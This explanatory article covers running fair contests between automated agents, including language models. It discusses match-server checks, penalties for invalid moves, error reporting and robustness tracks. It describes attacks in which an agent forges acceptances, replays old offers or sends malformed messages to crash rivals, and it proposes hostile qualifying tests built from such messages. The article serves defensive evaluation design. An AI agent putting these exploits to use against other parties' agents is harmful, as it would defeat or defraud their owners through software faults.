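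The argument is also stronger for some weaknesses than for others. A poker program that profits from an opponent's excessive folding has shown skill at poker, but one that wins because its opponent crashes on a long message has shown, at most, skill at finding bugs. The organiser of a security contest may want to measure that skill, and can do so by giving every entrant the same dummy bots with known faults, as Billings did with weak strategies. Scores against those bots would measure the same ability for everyone and would not depend on which entrants' code happened to break.

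## Rules and match software for a fair evaluation

Contest organisers disagree about whether to count wins that exploit errors in an opponent's code. In the Darwin Game, lsusr let bots attack any program that simulated them. Billings kept Nostradamus out of the main rock-paper-scissors contest because it could predict another program's random numbers.

### Should a win through faulty code count?

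Supporters of counting these wins argue that robustness is part of competence, so a seller that hands goods to the wrong buyer is a bad seller even if it sets its prices well. Schroeder de Witt expects agents with competing goals to deal with each other across internet platforms soon, where a careless agent would meet hostile ones. An evaluator who looked only at the trades of the bot 0xbad would have recommended it, since it had just made about a million dollars, but a stranger then took all its funds.

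Critics answer that the score then measures careful programming and luck in which opponents an agent faces, instead of the ability the benchmark is named for. In the five-agent example, X came first only because two people entered faulty agents. With language models, the fault may be in the wrapper code, which researchers usually write, rather than in the model itself.

*LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested language models against an opponent that moved at random, shows how misleading a single score can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9%, and only 73.6% of its games finished without interruption. GPT-4.5 had a similar score, 46.6%, for a different reason. None of its games were cut short by invalid actions, but 90.9% reached the move limit and counted as draws. When GPT-4.1 combined Gemini's answers with those of a smaller model, every game finished and the score rose 37 points to 78.9%. Winning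 every interrupted game would have added at most 26 points, so the extra models probably improved the play as well.

A contest is a poor test even of robustness, because it reveals only the errors that some opponent happens to trigger. F1 and F2 would have looked sound if X had not entered. This limitation remains even if, as supporters can reply, every entrant had the chance to test its code and a full round robin gives everyone the same faulty opponents.

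Which side is right depends on what the organisers say they are measuring. In the Supply Chain Management League, agents run simulated factories and negotiate their purchases and sales. Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* that the game "emphasizes negotiation and de-emphasizes operations". A win caused by a rival's crash is therefore noise in that league, though it might not be in a security contest. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which runs that league, also runs the *Automated Negotiation League*, which rewards agents for deceiving their opponents. Misleading an opponent about one's preferences is therefore a skill there, but that doesn't mean agents may forge messages from the server.

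An entrant who uses an exploit the rules allow has done nothing wrong, but the score can still mislead people who read it as a measure of negotiating skill. If a benchmark is named after an ability, its organisers should usually prevent protocol errors in the main contest and test robustness separately.

### What the match server can check

The server can identify each sender by its connection, as the poker server does, and add the sender's name and a sequence number to every message it delivers. This prevents agents from forging names, but it would not have protected seller B in the first story, because C sent ACCEPT under its own name.

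To prevent that sale, the server has to keep track of the offers itself:

```
on_message(connection, type, n):
    sender = owner(connection)
    if not well_formed(type, n): return reject(sender)
    if type == ACCEPT:
        if n not in open_offers: return reject(sender)
        if sender != open_offers[n].buyer: return reject(sender)
        close(n)
    deliver(sender, next_number(), type, n)
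```

The server must also close B's old offer whenever B makes a new one. The two kinds of server then handle C's tricks differently:

| What C does | Server that only adds names and numbers | Server that also tracks offers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an offer made to A | B sells unless its code checks the name | Rejects the message |
| Accepts the old offer at 40 | B sells unless its code checks the offer number | Rejects the message |
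| Sends the same ACCEPT twice | B sells twice unless its code closes the offer | Rejects the second message |
| Claims to be A | Shows that C sent the message | Shows that C sent the message |
| Says that A has withdrawn | B must decide whether to believe it | B must decide whether to believe it |
| Waits for B to set a price that is too low | B loses money | B loses money |

The third row shows why a sequence number on each message is not enough. If C sends a second ACCEPT, the server gives it a new number, so it looks like a fresh message. Only the state of the offer shows that B has already sold the unit.

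A well-chosen protocol can leave even less to check. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) describes a supply chain league in which two agents negotiate in private and take turns, and each can accept the last offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. A third agent can't accept an offer because it is not part of the negotiation, and neither agent can accept an old offer because each counteroffer replaces the previous one.

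Private channels help only if the server enforces them. If the server hides B's offer from C but honors an ACCEPT from any agent, C can guess that the first offer is number 1 and accept it.

Each agent should also run in a separate process, with its own limits on memory and computation, so that it can't read a rival's memory or slow the rival down by overusing a shared processor. This isolation would not have protected AbstractSpyTreeBot, which ran MeasureBot's code inside its own program. An organiser who allows simulation can provide a function that runs the opponent's code in a separate process and returns only its move.

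These measures require the organiser to write more code, and a mistake in that code affects every match. They also limit what agents can say to each other. Schroeder de Witt considers free-form communication essential for agents that handle many kinds of task, and expects trade-offs between security and performance. One compromise is to put the terms of a deal in fixed fields, which the server checks, and leave the rest as text labelled with the sender's name. The receiving agent then has to judge only the text.

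The biggest drawback of a protective server is that it hides weaknesses. B would do well in a contest with offer tracking, and its owner might then connect it to a market without it.

### What happens after an invalid action

Even with a strict server, agents will send invalid moves, answer late or crash. The organiser's response determines how much an opponent can gain by provoking such errors.

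| Response | Opponent's gain from one error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | The whole match | Gives opponents the strongest reason to provoke errors |
| Default action | Usually one turn | A badly chosen default can decide the match |
| Retry | Little, unless the error recurs | Takes time and may reveal hidden information |
| Correction to a legal action | Usually little | The server makes part of the agent's decision |
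| Replay of the match | None if it was winning | A losing agent can crash on purpose |

Suppose an agent expects 50 of the 100 points in a match, and loses 2 if it tries to provoke an error and fails. If an error forfeits the match, a successful attempt gains 50 points, so by the break-even formula the attempt raises the agent's expected score when more than one opponent in 26 has the fault. If the match software instead substitutes a default action, and the opponent loses only a turn worth 2 points, more than half of opponents must have the fault. A default action protects less well against an attacker that can trigger the error every turn, since 25 lost turns would lose the opponent as many points as a forfeit.

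Pommerman, a game in which agents try to blow each other up with bombs, combines two of these responses. Under Pommerman's *Rules and Submission*, a team loses the match if a bug crashes the container of one of its agents. If an agent takes longer than 100 milliseconds to answer, the server plays Stop for it and the match continues.

It is sensible to treat a crash differently from a late reply, because a crashed agent can't continue but a slow one may recover on the next turn. A late agent stands still for the turn, which is almost harmless in an empty corridor but can be fatal next to a bomb. Where agents can exchange messages, the server also sends (0, 0) on the late agent's behalf. Ordinary messages contain only numbers from 1 to 8, so a teammate can recognise the substitute, but code that assumes the ordinary range might fail on it. Organisers should therefore include their default messages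 in the tests they give entrants.

The default move also shouldn't favour either side. MindGames turned garbled decisions into "cooperate", which could give the opponent points. If the default is better than the move an agent would have chosen, the agent can benefit from answering late on purpose.

Retries are common with language models. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had 12 models play Chinese chess endgames against a strong program, and ended a trial as a loss after more than three illegal moves in a row. When the models saw the board and the legal moves after every turn, an average of 2.7% of trials ended because of invalid actions or missing commands. In a restricted setting without this information, the average was 27.6%.

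The restricted setting also had different instructions and feedback, so hiding the board may not have been the main cause. In a further test, the researchers kept the normal instructions but removed the board updates and the extra commands. GPT-5.5 then won 38.1% of trials on positions it had solved before, compared with 39.7% with everything available and 9.5% in the restricted setting. These are win rates, not error rates, but they show that an organiser's instructions can affect results more than the information the game provides.

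An error message before a retry can make a model more likely to repeat the failed move. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight small language models on three games. After a failed move, the software added the move and an error message to the conversation and asked again. On average, this multiplied the failed move's probability by about four for each token (a short piece of text) in the move. Moves that a model was already likely to play became less likely, but the model still repeated 38% of them when it always chose the most likely text.

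Telling the models not to repeat the move had no effect. Describing the failure without quoting the move worked better on average. Blocking the move stopped exact repeats but not other illegal moves. Only four of the eight models clearly showed the problem, one showed the opposite, and all eight were far smaller than today's leading models. An organiser should therefore compare several error messages on the models entering the contest.

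If the match software corrects invalid actions, opponents have little reason to provoke them. For example, a poker server might reduce an oversized bet to the money the player has left. But the agent's developer may never discover the fault, and the score partly reflects the server's choice of correction, so the log should keep both the original and corrected actions.

An organiser can also score the two agents separately after a fault, giving the faulty agent zero for the match and its opponent only the average of that opponent's other matches. In the five-agent example with the Fs repaired, X expects 40 points against S and averages about 53 against the others. Crashing S would gain X about 13 points, compared with 60 under an ordinary forfeit. The drawback is that some rating methods require the points in a match to add up to 100, and under this rule they no longer do.

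### Reporting the errors

The supply chain league publishes error counts with its results. ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results* list exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program, in six categories: agent, simulation, mechanism, contract, negotiation and other. These categories help separate faults in the entries from faults in the league's own software. All six counts were zero in that tournament, which had 21 agents and 3,800 simulations. They were also zero in the nine OneShot tournaments before it, for a total of 28,500 simulations. The league's Standard track also had no exceptions in the 4,620 simulations reported in ANAC's *Tournament 19206 Results*.

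These counts are good evidence that crashes did not determine the rankings. They can't rule out every protocol error, because a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. For example, B's program would have raised no exception when it sold to C. An agent can also catch its own errors and continue with a useless default.

Nonzero exception counts can help identify what triggers a fault. For a tournament in the sister negotiation league, ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* report 80 exceptions in 25,600 negotiations, all from an agent called Staborn Negotiator. Each of the 40 agents in the tournament had a partner's exception in exactly two of its 1,280 negotiations. This even spread suggests that something in the negotiation scenarios, rather than a particular opponent, triggered the fault.

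The table also shows roughly how much the exceptions could have affected the ranking. The highest score in any negotiation was 10,000. If both exceptions had changed an opponent's result by that much, its average would have changed by about 16 points. The top two agents were 62 points apart, so the exceptions almost certainly did not decide first place. They could have changed the order of some agents in the middle of the ranking, where the gaps were smaller.

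Publishing errors during a season shows rivals which agents to attack. In March 2024, ANAC (2024) began to display the number of exceptions from every agent on its leaderboard and to give authors the details needed to find the cause. Where opponents can trigger each other's faults, an organiser could show each author only their own agent's count until entries close, then publish all the counts.

### Helping entrants find their own faults

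The organiser can provide a reference client library, which is tested code that reads messages, checks the sender and the step, and answers before the deadline. Entrants then only have to write the strategy. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) offers similar help with its agent skeletons. But a bug in a shared library makes every agent that uses it faulty, the same danger as with the clones' shared code in the Darwin Game. The library may also tie entrants to one programming language, which Pommerman avoids by accepting any program that answers requests in the required format.

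Entrants also need to test the finished agent. The supply chain league runs every upload automatically so that authors see errors before the official tournament, and Pommerman lets entrants try their agents on its servers. But B's original program would pass a test in which all the other agents behave. A qualifying test should include hostile messages as well:

- an acceptance from the wrong agent, an acceptance of an old offer, and the same acceptance twice
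- messages that are empty, too short, too long or out of order
- an opponent that never answers
- legal but extreme moves, such as the distant squares that crashed the tic-tac-toe programs

An agent should ignore an improper message. To check this, the tester can run the same match twice with the same random numbers, once with the message and once without, and see whether the agent's later moves differ. A program like B fails this test immediately.

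This comparison doesn't work as well for language models, whose answers can vary even when the input is the same. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Authors may prepare only for the attacks they know about, so the organiser should publish the kinds of message in the test but keep some of the exact messages secret.

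Tests are useful only if entrants have time to fix the faults they find. The supply chain league's 2026 schedule gave them three weeks, with a preliminary agent due by May 25 and the final one by June 15. But opponents can use the same weeks to study each other's agents, and a team can improve its strategy while claiming to fix a bug. After the final deadline, the organiser could accept only fixes for faults recorded in the logs and rerun the affected matches. Updates to other software can also change how an agent behaves, so in 2024 the league required entrants to record the exact versions of Python and its libraries that their agents used.

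### Rules and a separate robustness track

Organisers should say before the contest whether entrants may exploit the match server, use protocol errors in opposing agents, or obstruct opponents with legal moves. The rules of CAR-bench, a competition for AI agents, forbid entrants to "exploit evaluator internals". Pommerman disqualifies anyone who finds a way to control two teammates with one central program. Neither rule settles whether an agent may send an opponent a message designed to crash it, so a contest where this is possible needs a separate rule about it.

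A rule against hostile messages should apply regardless of the sender's intent. Hahn's team crashed other Battlecode robots by accident, and an organiser reading only the logs could not have distinguished that from an attack. The server can reject the message and apply the same small penalty in both cases. Organisers should also say which rules they are enforcing. The league's leaderboards list disqualified agents with the reasons, and ANAC (2026) marks violations of its naming rule "enforcement OFF".

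Rules can't remove every unwanted tactic. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2006), in *An analysis of the 2004 supply chain management Trading Agent Competition*, studied a contest whose organisers had changed the rules on buying components. Buying early was still an important strategy after the change, and a new strategy of blocking rivals' access to suppliers was pivotal in the finals. Message checks are unlikely to stop this kind of blocking, because a valid order can still obstruct a rival.

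Organisers can give contested behaviour its own track. The supply chain league had a collusion track, which appears in the list of entrants for SCML (2022) but did not run in 2024. In a robustness track, the organiser would switch off the server's protective checks and run the same attacks against every agent to measure how much each one depends on the server. In the example where B raised its price, B would receive 70 with offer tracking and 40 without it.

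The robustness score also addresses the supporters' main argument, because it measures whether an agent can survive hostile opponents without letting successful attacks decide the main ranking. However, the organiser has to keep updating the set of attacks, and publishing them can help people attack agents already in use. An agent that passes has resisted only the attacks in the set, so the organiser should let entrants submit new ones.

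### Checklist for organisers

1. State what the score measures and which exploits the rules allow.
2. Identify senders by their connections, and check the form of every message.
3. Have the server track offers and turns, unless handling them is part of the skill being tested.
4. Run each agent in its own process, with fixed limits on time and memory.
5. Choose a response to invalid actions that gives opponents little reason to provoke them.
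6. Provide tested client code and a hostile qualifying test, and leave time for repairs.
7. Publish errors by agent and by opponent, including actions that the server corrected.
8. Measure robustness separately, with the same attacks for everyone.
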